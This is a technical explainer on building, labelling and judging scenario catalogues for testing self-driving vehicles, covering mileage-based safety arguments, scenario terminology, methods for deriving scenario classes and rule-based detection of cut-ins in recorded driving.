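# Building, labelling and judging scenario catalogues for testing self-driving vehicles

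## What a scenario catalogue is and why test programmes use one

A scenario catalogue is a list of kinds of driving situation, each with a definition, from which engineers draw the tests for a self-driving vehicle. One entry might be the cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead of the vehicle under test. Developers run their systems through many versions of each entry, in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads, and use the results to argue that the vehicle is safe enough to release. The argument holds only if the list contains the situations that matter. Much of the material for such lists comes from recordings of real traffic, which software or human annotators sort into the entries. They sometimes make mistakes, and some situations never appear in the recordings, so it is unclear how far to trust a claim that the list is complete.

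### Why driving alone is not enough

The simplest proof of safety would be a long record of driving without serious accidents. Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that the record would have to cover millions of miles, if not billions.

Their benchmark was the American human driver, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a vehicle has a probability F of a fatal failure in any one mile, the probability that it gets through n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. A clean run proves something only if a vehicle no better than the benchmark would rarely manage it. Putting "rarely" at 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence, and solving for n gives

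n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles,

or about 440 million km. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years for it.

This is the easiest case, since it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate the death rate to within 20%. Showing that the vehicles are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, would take 11 billion miles, or about five centuries for the same fleet. More frequent events need less driving: 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. So a developer can learn something about ordinary crashes by driving before release, but very little about deaths.

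The same calculation appears in an annex of ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". The standard covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for instance when the software misinterprets sensor data. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out two conditions that make the distance harder to use than the formula suggests. First, if the hazardous event occurs before the full distance is driven, the vehicle has failed. The testers may not extend the drive, because that would raise the chance of passing a bad system by luck. Second, the distance counts only if the test routes cover the relevant scenarios, so testers who rely on mileage must still judge which situations the miles contain. A car that drives 275 million miles on empty motorways, for example, meets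 hardly any cut-ins.

Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016. Waymo, which runs a ride-hailing service in the United States, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the RAND lower bound. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human benchmark. This is strong evidence about the service as it has run so far, but the miles were driven after release. Waymo describes the data as retrospective validation and decides whether a new software version is ready through its safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas in the data gets much snow, so the figures are little evidence of how a different system would handle a cut-in on a freeway in winter.

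### Choosing situations instead of distance

In scenario-based testing, engineers decide which situations matter and produce them on purpose, because most test miles are uneventful. If a close cut-in happened once every 10,000 km (an invented figure), a fleet would have to drive a million kilometres to meet a hundred of them, and the testers could not choose the gap, the speed or the weather. An engineer with a simulator can run a hundred in a morning and vary all three.

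Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe testing in simulation, on a proving ground and on public roads. Simulation can cover many variants quickly and safely, but physical tests are still needed to validate its models. They also want the tests to include common situations as well as hard ones, because hard ones alone would not show how the system performs across its whole range of use.

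Unlike distance testing, a scenario test measures the risk in only one scenario, which Betschinske and colleagues call microscopic risk. The public is exposed to macroscopic risk, such as the rate of fatal accidents over all driving. To estimate macroscopic risk from scenario tests, a developer needs to know how often each scenario occurs on real roads (its exposure, per hour or per kilometre) and be confident that the catalogue omits nothing important. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing road testing, including scenario-based testing, and found that none could replace road testing entirely.

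### The terms, on one cut-in

The ego vehicle is the vehicle under test or the one from whose position someone describes the events. In one example, it travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway. A car overtakes it on the left, then moves into the middle lane and ends up 12 m ahead.

A *scene* is a snapshot of the road users' positions and their surroundings, for example at the moment when the other car's front wheel touches the lane marking. Some writers let a scene last a short while. A *scenario* is the whole stretch of driving, in this case from the overtaking to the point where the ego vehicle has restored a safe gap. ISO 34501, the standard vocabulary for test scenarios, defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes that usually includes the automated vehicle and its interactions as it drives. ISO 21448 describes it as the relation in time between several scenes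 and adds goals and values, so a description of the cut-in would also state that the ego vehicle means to stay in its lane. Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024) note in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* that no definition of the term applies universally, but both standards define it in terms of a sequence of scenes.

A *scenario class*, which many sources call a category or type, is a named group of scenarios that share defining features. The class "cut-in", for example, might cover scenarios in which another vehicle enters the ego vehicle's lane from an adjacent lane and ends up in front of it. A *logical scenario* describes the class by parameters with ranges or distributions, such as a gap of 5 to 80 m, an ego speed of 20 to 36 m/s and a lane change that takes 2 to 8 seconds. A simulator can run only *concrete scenarios*, in which an engineer has fixed every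 value, such as a cut-in with a gap of 12 m and an ego speed of 25 m/s.

The *scenario catalogue* holds the classes and their definitions, while the *scenario database* holds the concrete scenarios, perhaps many thousands of individual cut-ins, each with its own parameter values. The distinction matters because a database can gain many cut-ins while the classes in the catalogue stay the same. Op den Camp and de Gelder name Safety Pool, StreetWise, ADScene and Scenario.center as examples of databases.

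Two kinds of annotation connect recordings to these structures. A *label* assigns a class to a stretch of recorded driving with a start and end time, such as "cut-in, from 14:03:07.2 to 14:03:11.8". A *tag* attaches one descriptive attribute, such as "rain" or "vehicle on the left".

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For a motorway system, it might be motorways at speeds up to 130 km/h, by day or night, in rain but not snow. The cut-in at 12 m in rain falls inside this ODD. The same manoeuvre on a snow-covered road falls outside it, so the developer need not test it as normal operation, though the vehicle still has to cope if snow starts during a journey.

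### Six layers for describing a situation

A cut-in happens on a particular road in particular weather, and a team describing scenarios needs a way to make sure it has not forgotten either. The usual tool is the six-layer model, which came from the German research project PEGASUS and was first used for motorways. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended it to cities by adding roadside structures, traffic light states and further kinds of road user.

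| Layer | What belongs there | In the motorway cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road network and traffic guidance objects | Three lanes, dashed markings, a speed limit sign |
| 2 | Roadside structures | A noise barrier beside the carriageway |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Yellow markings that narrow the lanes at roadworks |
| 4 | Moving objects | The ego vehicle, the car that cuts in, a lorry ahead |
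| 5 | Environmental conditions | Rain, dusk |
| 6 | Digital information | A radio message warning of a queue ahead |

The definition of a cut-in uses only layer 4 and the lanes of layer 1. The other details in the right-hand column can change and the event is still a cut-in, so they are normally recorded as tags or parameters. They can still matter in a test. Spray from a wet road, for example, may hide the other car from a camera for a critical half second.

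The model is useful as a checklist, because a team with no tags on layer 3 can see that it has forgotten roadworks, but it does not list the items that belong in each layer. To supply them, *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) builds an ontology (a formal vocabulary of objects, properties and relations that a computer can process) on top of the layers, though someone still has to think of each object to include.

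### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four groups by whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead the system into hazardous behaviour. Cut-ins can provide an example of each group.

- Known and not hazardous: a car moves in 80 m ahead at the same speed, and the ego vehicle hardly has to react.
- Known and hazardous: a car moves in at 12 m in heavy spray, and the developer has already seen the system brake too late.
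- Unknown and hazardous: a transporter carrying a car that faces backwards moves into the lane, the software takes the load for oncoming traffic, and the ego vehicle brakes hard in front of a lorry. Nobody on the team had thought of this.
- Unknown and not hazardous: a car cuts in with some odd load on its roof that no one has listed, and nothing happens.

Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the self-driving system as well as the road. One vehicle may fail to handle a cut-in at 12 m that another handles routinely, so two developers with the same catalogue can label different scenarios as hazardous.

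The standard sets separate tasks for known and unknown scenarios. For known ones, as Betschinske and colleagues summarise it, developers test individual parts, such as the sensing or planning software, and then the whole vehicle. For unknown ones, they have to show that the remaining risk stays within the limit they set at the start, and the recommended methods are exploration of real traffic and long-term fleet tests. Road driving is therefore used to search for situations that nobody has listed. Once one is found, it counts as known, and the developer can add it to the catalogue, test it and modify the system if necessary. Nobody can count the unknown hazardous scenarios that remain, and a catalogue does not show how many there are because it lists only known ones.

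### Completeness and coverage

People who consider a catalogue good enough tend to describe it in terms of *completeness* or *coverage*, which Glasmacher and colleagues strictly distinguish. They apply completeness to a scenario concept, which is a set of classes with their definitions, the relations between them, and a stated scope and purpose. Whether a concept is sufficiently complete for a use is a yes-or-no question, and it is "if all relevant driving situations are adequately captured". Coverage measures the extent to which a set of scenarios or parameters represents an ODD or some other predefined set, so it can be stated as a figure such as "x per cent of the scenarios".

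Gap and speed vary continuously, so nobody can list every concrete cut-in, and it makes no sense to call a collection of them complete. One can check whether the catalogue has a class for cut-ins, and separately how well the recorded cut-ins cover the range of gaps and speeds.

Suppose a team records 200 hours of motorway driving and uses four classes: driving freely, following, cut-in, and lane change by the ego vehicle. Its software assigns a class to every second, so coverage of the data set is 100%. No one drove the wrong way down the carriageway in those 200 hours, and the catalogue has no class for it. This gap does not lower the score, because the team measured coverage only against those recordings. The catalogue is still incomplete for any system meant to drive on motorways, and another 200 hours would most likely produce the same 100%.

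Glasmacher and colleagues applied their scenario classes to inD, a data set of 13,499 trajectories from four urban intersections in Germany. They found 59,253 elementary scenarios, and every second of the data fell into at least one class. They concluded that the classes were complete for that data set at the chosen level of abstraction, but that four intersections are far from enough for a realistic operational design domain (ODD). They also required each labelling rule to define a thing by what it is, not merely by what it is not. With a class such as "non-vehicle", the software could classify anything, including objects nobody had foreseen, so full coverage would be automatic.

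### From recording to safety claim

A team records traffic and chooses the scenario classes, partly from the recordings and partly from accident data and expert knowledge. Annotators or software then label the recordings. The labelled cut-ins go into a database, which provides their exposure and a distribution for each parameter, and engineers draw concrete tests from these. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe how to estimate risk from the results by multiplying each scenario's exposure, the probability of a crash in it and the severity of the consequences, then adding up the products over the whole ODD. The total can serve as evidence in a safety argument.

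A wrong label at the third step affects the steps after it. If 1,000 hours of recording contain 500 real cut-ins and the software labels 100 of them as "following", the measured exposure of cut-ins drops from 0.5 to 0.4 per hour, and their contribution to the estimated risk drops by a fifth. The 100 mislabelled events are counted under "following", where a crash is less likely in simulation, so the total risk comes out too low. The error is worse if those 100 are mostly the cut-ins with the smallest gaps, because the distribution of gaps then shifts as well and the engineers draw tests that are milder than real traffic.

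Omitting a class from the catalogue is an earlier error than mislabelling a scenario, and it is harder to detect. The missing class has no exposure estimate and no tests, so it counts as zero in the total risk. Sometimes the recordings do contain the situation, and the software assigns it to the nearest existing class. For example, it labels a motorcycle that rides between two lanes and moves into the gap ahead of the ego vehicle as a cut-in. Reviewers can at least find that wrong label by checking the cut-ins by hand.

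## Choosing the scenario classes

How a team derives its classes affects which ones it will miss. In *Defining operating scenarios*, written for a safety programme at the University of York, Hawkins considers the scenarios on public roads too numerous to specify exhaustively in detail, and recommends keeping descriptions as simple as possible without losing anything that could matter for the hazard analysis. Teams trying to do this have produced very different lists.

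### Asking experts

The most direct method is to ask people who know traffic to write down the situations they consider important. *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) describes how the testing centre CETRAN and the Dutch research organisation TNO did this in Singapore with a system of tags. Experts arrange the tags in trees. The tree for a vehicle's sideways movement, for example, branches into going straight, changing lane, turning and swerving. A class is a combination of tags. In the class "cut in at merging lanes", the ego vehicle has the tags "going straight" and "driving forward", and the other vehicle has "changing lane" and "driving forward". A further tag on the other vehicle switches from "no leader" to "leader", because it ends up in front of the ego vehicle. The road has the tags "straight" and "merge". No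 tag specifies the direction of the lane change, so the class includes cut-ins from either side.

TNO's StreetWise database also defines its classes by tags. De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, refer to descriptions of 67 classes and grade classes on five levels of maturity. At the first level, someone has thought of the class. The second requires a description and a video example, and the third requires rules that software can use to find the class in recordings. At the fourth there are many detections and initial statistics, and at the fifth the definition has been stable for a long time and the statistics are accurate. Many of the described classes have no detection software yet, so a class can be in the catalogue without any scenarios in the database. Expert lists miss situations mainly because a class can't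 reach even the first level until someone has seen or imagined the situation.

The French transport ministry tried to widen the search by asking for scenarios from several angles. Its transport directorate, DGITM, held a seminar in September 2024 with officials and technical organisations, and DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) contains the resulting lists of functional scenarios (classes described in words, without parameter ranges). They fall into seven families:

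- manoeuvres that examiners assess in driving tests
- situations common in accident data
- conflicts at intersections
- encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users elsewhere
- secondary accidents involving a third road user
- situations that call for caution without an immediate risk of collision
- courtesy, such as letting another driver merge.

The accident family alone has several kinds of cut-in, such as a car crossing multiple lanes to reach an exit or cutting in with a very large difference in speed. It also has a vehicle coming the wrong way in the ego vehicle's lane, the class that the 200 hours of motorway recordings in the earlier example could not supply.

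The seminar participants came up with scenarios that were on none of the existing lists, which suggests that another seminar would find more. DGITM acknowledges that it is hard to document that an expert list is representative, and gives its own lists no regulatory value. It would use such a list to check manufacturers, since a regulator has grounds to suspect that a developer that ignored a listed scenario within its ODD also overlooked other foreseeable situations. According to Glasmacher and colleagues, experts also seldom record their assumptions and reasoning when they compile these collections. If a list has no class for wrong-way drivers, a reader cannot tell whether the experts rejected the class or forgot it.

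### Starting from crashes

Crash records give the experts firmer evidence for choosing classes. Analysts sort reported crashes by what the vehicles were doing just before impact, and each common pattern becomes a class. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, lists about 50 functional scenarios. According to DGITM, the list comes from a 2007 analysis of situations preceding crashes in the United States.

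A list drawn from crash records contains situations known to hurt people, which is a strong reason to test them. But nearly all the drivers in those records were human. A situation that people handle easily produces few crashes and may never become a class, even if a self-driving vehicle handles it badly. For example, few human drivers would mistake a backward-facing car on a transporter for oncoming traffic, but a self-driving vehicle might. Crash records also omit close cut-ins where someone braked in time, so they cannot show how often a class occurs in ordinary driving.

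### Combining properties

A team can list the properties that distinguish situations and have a computer generate the combinations, instead of naming each whole situation. DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022) recommends this approach, with a few independent layers of description so that the values combine freely. The team then compares the result with accident databases, risk analyses and driving data, and adds any missing descriptors.

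Weber, Glasmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Driving Scenario Concept for Urban Traffic*, use an ontology to derive "base scenarios", each involving the ego vehicle and one other road user. Glasmacher and colleagues explain that the ontology sorts abstract traffic properties into groups of mutually exclusive alternatives. Some concepts are reusable, such as "following", which yields one class for following a car along a road and another for following it through a left turn. The base scenarios are complete if the properties are complete and the ontology generates every meaningful combination. Those are demanding conditions, but reviewers can examine a short list of properties more easily than a long list of situations.

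*Evidence-based derivation of base scenarios for the highway* (2022), published by the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), defines three kinds of building block for motorway scenarios: steady driving states, transitions between them, and interactions superimposed on both. More complex scenarios combine these blocks.

A small example shows what combination adds. Suppose the ego vehicle stays in the middle lane of the motorway and there is one other car, with four properties:

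- position at the start: ahead, alongside or behind
- lane at the start: the ego vehicle's lane or an adjacent one
- speed relative to the ego vehicle: slower, about equal or faster
- manoeuvre: keeps its lane, moves into the ego vehicle's lane, or moves out of it.

The values combine in 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 ways. A car cannot be alongside the ego vehicle in the same lane, which removes 9 combinations. A car already in the ego vehicle's lane cannot move into it, which removes another 6, and a car in an adjacent lane cannot move out of the ego vehicle's lane, which removes another 9. That leaves 30 combinations, or ten patterns at three relative speeds each.

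*Hi-Drive Driving Scenario Concept* (Sonntag, Weber and colleagues, 2023) presents 36 scenario classes for Hi-Drive, a European research project on automated driving. The researchers collected and harmonised the scenarios that the project's evaluations needed, so in this respect their list is an expert list. For comparison, the table shows the closest Hi-Drive class for each pattern.

| Other car at the start | Manoeuvre | Closest Hi-Drive class |
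|---|---|---|
| Same lane, ahead | Keeps lane | Following, or approaching if it is slower |
| Same lane, ahead | Moves out | None of its own |
| Same lane, behind | Keeps lane | None of its own |
| Same lane, behind | Moves out | None of its own |
| Adjacent lane, ahead | Keeps lane | None of its own |
| Adjacent lane, ahead | Moves in | Cut-in with a rear-end conflict |
| Adjacent lane, alongside | Keeps lane | None of its own |
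| Adjacent lane, alongside | Moves in | Cut-in with a sideswipe conflict |
| Adjacent lane, behind | Keeps lane | None of its own |
| Adjacent lane, behind | Moves in | None of its own |

Seven of the ten patterns, or 21 of the 30 combinations, have no class of their own. Some hardly matter, such as a car ahead in the next lane that stays there, but others do. A car in front that moves out of the lane may reveal a stationary vehicle it had hidden, and a car that moves in close behind limits how hard the ego vehicle can safely brake. Sonntag and colleagues deliberately left out whatever the project did not need, but a team that reused the list for a safety argument would still have these gaps.

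The 30 combinations also have gaps. The French cut-in across several lanes is missing because the example allows only two lane positions, and the wrong-way driver because direction of travel is not among the properties. The first deletion also removed a real situation, since a motorcycle can ride alongside a car in the same lane. Combination produces every arrangement of the chosen properties but misses scenarios that depend on any other property. The properties needed depend partly on the system. Glasmacher and colleagues note that radar cannot detect colour, so a catalogue for a function that uses only radar can leave colour out.

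### Trees of features

Some features can occur only when others are present. For example, a vehicle can change lanes only on a multi-lane road. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) handle such dependencies in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* by arranging features in a tree, with "lane change" below "multi-lane road". Each branching point specifies how many of the features below it may be present at once. A logical formula determines whether a recording has a feature. For instance, a vehicle counts as driving through a junction if its road is a junction in at least 80% of the recorded time steps. Every permitted combination of features is a class, so n independent yes-or-no features give 2ⁿ classes.

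Schallau and colleagues tried this on simulated city traffic, which they cut into 113,767 segments. The segments contained only 26% of the classes in the full tree, and 3,702 classes never occurred. Researchers cannot calculate such a figure from an expert list, because the list does not include the classes the experts left out.

The figure of 3,702 is hard to interpret because the tree gives only an upper limit on the number of possible classes. Some of the 3,702 may be impossible in traffic, while others are merely rare. Schallau and colleagues judged that there were too many classes to review in detail, so they looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. They found five, including overtaking combined with a lane change. That combination is ordinary on real roads, so its absence probably comes from how the simulated drivers behave or how the formulas define the two features.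 Like any other combination method, the tree also misses anything that was not included as a feature.

### Grouping recordings by similarity

Clustering starts from the recordings and needs no list of classes. An algorithm converts each stretch of driving into numbers, such as positions, speeds and distances over time, and groups the stretches whose numbers are similar. People then try to identify what the stretches in each group have in common. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, describe an earlier study that clustered urban trajectories in this way to find common types of scenario and redundant recordings.

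Mühlenstädt and Bause compare two ways of organising traffic scenes. Both represent a scene as a graph, with road users as nodes and lines between them for the relations "leading", "following", "neighbour" and "opposite". The first method searches each graph for small patterns that a person has drawn, such as two cars in one lane with a third beside them. The second uses a neural network, trained to turn each graph into a point in a mathematical space, where an algorithm can look for clusters and for scenes far from all others. This can reveal an odd scene that nobody has described in advance.

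Clusters of numerically similar scenarios may not match situations that an assessor would recognise. Suppose the algorithm groups scenarios by speed, gap and braking. A cut-in at 12 m that forces the ego vehicle to brake hard will resemble a car in front braking suddenly, while a cut-in at 70 m will resemble steady following. The algorithm may put the two cut-ins into different clusters, so an assessor who wants to know how the vehicle handles cut-ins would have no single cluster to examine. Different features or a different number of clusters would also produce different groups from the same data.

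A cluster is defined only by its members and the algorithm's settings, so an assessor has no written rule for checking whether a new scenario belongs to it. A team can treat the cluster as a suggestion and write a rule after inspecting its members, but the rule then defines the class. Clustering also misses any situation absent from the recordings, and it may put one that occurs only once or twice into a larger group.

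### Exclusive or overlapping classes

Any team choosing scenario classes has to decide whether a moment of driving can belong to more than one. Sonntag and colleagues made the Hi-Drive classes mutually exclusive because the project would otherwise analyse some stretches of driving several times, which would distort the results. Exclusive classes also make it easier to add up risk, because a crash that belongs to two classes counts twice in the total unless the analyst corrects for it.

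StreetWise allows scenario classes to overlap, because several things can happen at once on a real road. If the ego vehicle changes lanes just as another car cuts in, StreetWise can record both events. Hi-Drive defines a cut-in as happening while the ego vehicle keeps its lane, so it counts the same moment only as a lane change. This keeps the classes separate but lowers the measured exposure to cut-ins. Overlapping classes are therefore better suited to a database that people search for test material, while exclusive classes work better for statistics that have to add up.

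### The "everything else" class

A team can also make any list exhaustive by adding a class for whatever remains. If Ω is the set of all driving situations and C₁ to Cₙ are the defined classes, the residual class is

R = Ω \ (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ).

The defined classes and R together make up Ω, whatever the defined classes are. A catalogue with only "cut-in" and "everything else" is therefore as exhaustive as one with 500 classes. Because every recording must fall into some class, exhaustiveness is no evidence that the list is good. The residual class is also useless for testing, because it might contain a wrong-way driver, a fallen ladder and a loose horse, which share no parameters that an engineer could use to generate a concrete scenario.

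Glasmacher and colleagues avoid this problem by ruling out negative definitions such as "non-vehicle" unless there is proof that the definition is sufficient for the system in question. A class with an ordinary name can also have a negative definition. Hi-Drive, for example, defines "uninfluenced driving" as following a lane without being influenced by objects in front. If the road ahead is clear and a lorry is 5 m behind the ego vehicle, the moment fits this definition, although a safety engineer would hardly call it uninfluenced. A residual class can still be useful as a queue for human review, as long as the team reports its size and does not count it towards completeness.

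### How fine the classes should be

Broad classes are easier to fill with data than narrow ones, but the scenarios in them vary more. De Gelder and colleagues suggest splitting "cut-in" into left and right if the statistics for the two sides differ significantly. They would also consider a separate class for cut-ins that require the ego vehicle to brake, since a car that moves in far ahead or pulls away quickly may require no response.

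Each split leaves fewer examples in each class. The 500 cut-ins in the earlier example are plenty for one class. Dividing them by side (two values), relative speed (three), weather (four) and day or night (two) produces 48 classes with about ten cut-ins each, which is too few to estimate a distribution of gaps with any confidence. Keeping one class and recording the details as tags avoids this problem. Hi-Drive records the direction of the ego vehicle's lane changes this way.

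Different teams will still define their classes differently. When Sonntag and colleagues matched their classes to the BASt base scenarios, they found that BASt did not distinguish lane changes a driver has to make from those a driver prefers to make. A cut-in with a rear-end conflict is one class in Hi-Drive but a sequence of two in BASt, where a leading object enters the lane and the ego vehicle approaches it. TNO's *New ISO 34504 provides guidance for safety assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) argues that stakeholders should agree on the structure for categorising scenarios rather than on a single set. With shared tags, two teams can at least see where their classes differ. Merging two classes is easy, but splitting one may require going back to the recordings.

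### One other road user or several

Limiting each class to one other road user keeps the catalogue small. The motorway example has 30 combinations for one other car. If these can occur together in any mix, including repeats, there are 465 combinations for two cars and 4,960 for three, including impossible ones.

A vehicle can pass two tests separately and fail when the situations coincide. It may brake correctly for a cut-in at 12 m and drive safely with a lorry close behind, yet cause a collision when it brakes hard for the cut-in with the lorry there. De Gelder and colleagues recommend a combined class where simultaneous events matter for safety, such as when the vehicle under test approaches a slower car but cannot overtake because another vehicle is passing in the next lane. Glasmacher and colleagues also build selected combinations from their base scenarios. They replay recorded movements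 for the rest of the traffic and adapt them to what the vehicle under test does, so the test can include other cars without a new class for each arrangement.

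## Labelling recorded driving

Once a team has chosen its scenario classes, it has to find examples of them in its recordings. The raw data contain images and radar measurements but no labels such as "cut-in". Software derives these labels in several steps, each with its own sources of error.

### From sensor data to a label

Most recordings come from the ego vehicle's own sensors or from a drone above the road. A car's sensors have blind spots, and other vehicles block their view. A drone avoids most of these problems, and because its recording has no ego vehicle, the software can treat each car in turn as the ego vehicle. This probably explains why *Chat2Scenario* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports 287 cut-ins in 27 minutes of drone data from a German motorway, while *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Manders and colleagues, 2020) reports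 36 in four hours of driving with one instrumented car. But a hovering drone records only one stretch of road.

The software next detects the objects in each frame and links detections of the same object into a *track*. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tracks break when the tracker uses only a forward-facing camera. In recordings from Argoverse 2, a public data set of 15-second drives in North America, 34.1% of 4,494 tracks broke into two or more pieces. If a track breaks during a cut-in, the data show one car disappearing from the next lane and a different car appearing ahead, rather than one car changing lanes.

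Each track must then be assigned to a lane. Reichenbächer, Rasch and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Scenarios in Field Data to Enable Validation of Highly Automated Driving*, used Mercedes-Benz test vehicles whose sensors assigned lanes by sideways offset alone, ignoring the course of the road. On bends, the sensors sometimes assigned a car overtaking on the outside to the ego vehicle's lane. In a bend of radius R, the road d metres ahead has curved about d²/(2R) away from a straight line drawn forward from the ego vehicle. At 60 m and a radius of 1,000 m, that is 1.8 m, just over half the width of a 3.5 m lane. So in a right-hand bend, a car that stays in the left lane can look like a cut-in.

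The software derives elementary activities, such as braking or changing lane, from the positions and speeds. It does this using thresholds, and a threshold that filters out sensor noise may also filter out a very slow lane change. The software then records the activities as tags and labels a particular combination of tags as a scenario with a start and an end. Even if all the measurements are correct, the label may be wrong because whoever defined the combination left out a condition or added an unnecessary one.

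### Finding a cut-in with tags

De Gelder and colleagues published a method of this kind with all its rules, for the StreetWise approach to scenario classes. Their software works through the recording a hundred times per second and assigns tags to three subjects:

- the ego vehicle: accelerating, decelerating or cruising, and changing lane left, changing lane right or following its lane
- every other vehicle: the same kinds of activity, plus its position (in front or behind; left, right, same lane or unclear) and whether it is the leader
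- the road: motorway or not, from the GPS position and a map.

To detect acceleration, the software uses the speed gained over the last second, because noise would constantly trigger a rule based on momentary acceleration. An acceleration begins when the vehicle has gained at least 0.1 m/s in the last second, does not fall below its current speed in the next second, and gains more than 1 m/s in total. Deceleration works the same way in reverse. The software labels everything else as cruising and merges cruising phases shorter than four seconds into the adjacent phases.

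The ego vehicle changes lane when its measured distances to both lane lines jump by more than a metre from one sample to the next. The distances jump because, in a move to the left, the old left line becomes the new right line.

For another car moving in from the left, let *l* be its distance past the left line of the ego vehicle's lane, negative while the car is still outside. The software detects a lane change when *l* goes from zero or below to above zero. It then searches backwards for the start, which is the last moment when the car either

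- had moved less than 0.25 m sideways in the previous second and was more than a tenth of a lane width outside the line, or
- was more than half a lane width outside the line.

The end is the first moment after the crossing when the mirror image of either condition holds, with the sideways movement measured over the following second. The leader is the closest car that is in front of the ego vehicle, in the same lane and within a set time gap.

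The definition of a cut-in has two parts, which de Gelder and colleagues call items. In item 1, the ego vehicle follows its lane on a motorway while another vehicle changes lane, left or right. In item 2, these conditions still hold and the other vehicle has become the leader. All the tags of an item must apply at the same instant, and item 2 must immediately follow item 1.

The table applies these rules to the cut-in from the first section, using invented measurements at half-second intervals. The ego vehicle follows the middle lane at 25 m/s, each lane is 3.5 m wide, and no other car is ahead.

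| Time (s) | Distance ahead (m) | *l* (m) | Sideways movement in last second (m) | Activity | Leader? | Item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.5 | −1.65 | 0.05 | Following lane | No | – |
| 1.5 | 8.0 | −1.55 | 0.15 | Changing lane right | No | 1 |
| 2.0 | 8.5 | −1.20 | 0.45 | Changing lane right | No | 1 |
| 2.5 | 9.0 | −0.60 | 0.95 | Changing lane right | No | 1 |
| 3.0 | 9.5 | 0.10 | 1.30 | Changing lane right | Yes | 2 |
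| 3.5 | 10.0 | 0.75 | 1.35 | Changing lane right | Yes | 2 |
| 4.0 | 10.5 | 1.25 | 1.15 | Changing lane right | Yes | 2 |
| 4.5 | 11.0 | 1.50 | 0.75 | Changing lane right | Yes | 2 |
| 5.0 | 11.5 | 1.60 | 0.35 | Following lane | Yes | – |
| 5.5 | 12.0 | 1.65 | 0.15 | Following lane | Yes | – |

The car crosses the line between 2.5 and 3.0 s. The software searches backwards to 1.5 s, when the car had last moved less than 0.25 m sideways in a second, and marks that as the start of the lane change. It then searches forwards and marks the end at 4.5 s, because the car moves only 0.15 m in the next second. The label is "cut-in, from 1.5 to 4.5 s".

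Now suppose the car was in a blind spot and the sensors first detected it at 3.5 s. Its first value of *l* is already positive, so the software finds no crossing and no lane change. The car is the leader from the moment it appears, and a catalogue with a class for following would probably count the event as following.

In a road test, the method's errors on cut-ins came from gaps and inaccuracies in the sensor data. The test car had three radars and a camera and drove a prescribed route, mostly on motorways. The software found 33 of the 36 cut-ins and reported three that had not happened, so precision and recall were both 92%. Of the three missed cut-ins, one involved a car hidden behind another vehicle and two involved cars coming out of the blind spot. All three false alarms came from inaccurate lane line measurements. For a second class, in which the ego vehicle changes lane after another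 car has overtaken it, the software found 18 of 19 events with no false alarms.

With 36 events, the true recall could plausibly be between about 78% and 97%. The cause of the misses is more worrying than their number, because a car that comes out of the blind spot beside the ego vehicle is likely to move in close ahead. The method may therefore tend to miss the most dangerous cut-ins.

### People, rules and trained classifiers

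Tag rules are one of several ways to label a recording. The alternatives need different inputs and make different mistakes.

| Labeller | What it needs | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Video and many hours of work | Poor judgement of acceleration; disagreement about start and end |
| Hand-written rules and state machines | Accurate tracks and lanes; experts to set thresholds | Missed events when a track breaks; false events from lane errors |
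| Trained classifiers | Many labelled examples of every class | Weak results on rare classes; split or merged events |
| Language models that write the search rules | Accurate tracks; a library of basic functions | Reversed relations; missing conditions; thresholds that are too strict |
| Vision-language models that judge images | Video and a description of each class | Misread images; unknown number of missed events |

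Human labels usually serve as the standard for the other methods, but people cannot see everything a definition requires. Zhao and colleagues had a person label an animation of the drone data and an independent reviewer check the labels. The team left out acceleration and braking because these were too hard to identify by eye. The work was also so slow that they labelled only one of the data set's 60 recordings.

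Reichenbächer and colleagues label recorded driving with a *state machine*, a program that is in one of several states at any time and moves between them when set conditions hold. It starts in "free driving". When another car is driving in an adjacent lane, the program enters the first act of a possible cut-in, and it advances as the car changes lane and the ego vehicle then follows it. If the conditions for neither the current act nor the next one hold, the program discards the possible cut-in. The method needs no training data, and an engineer can trace every decision.

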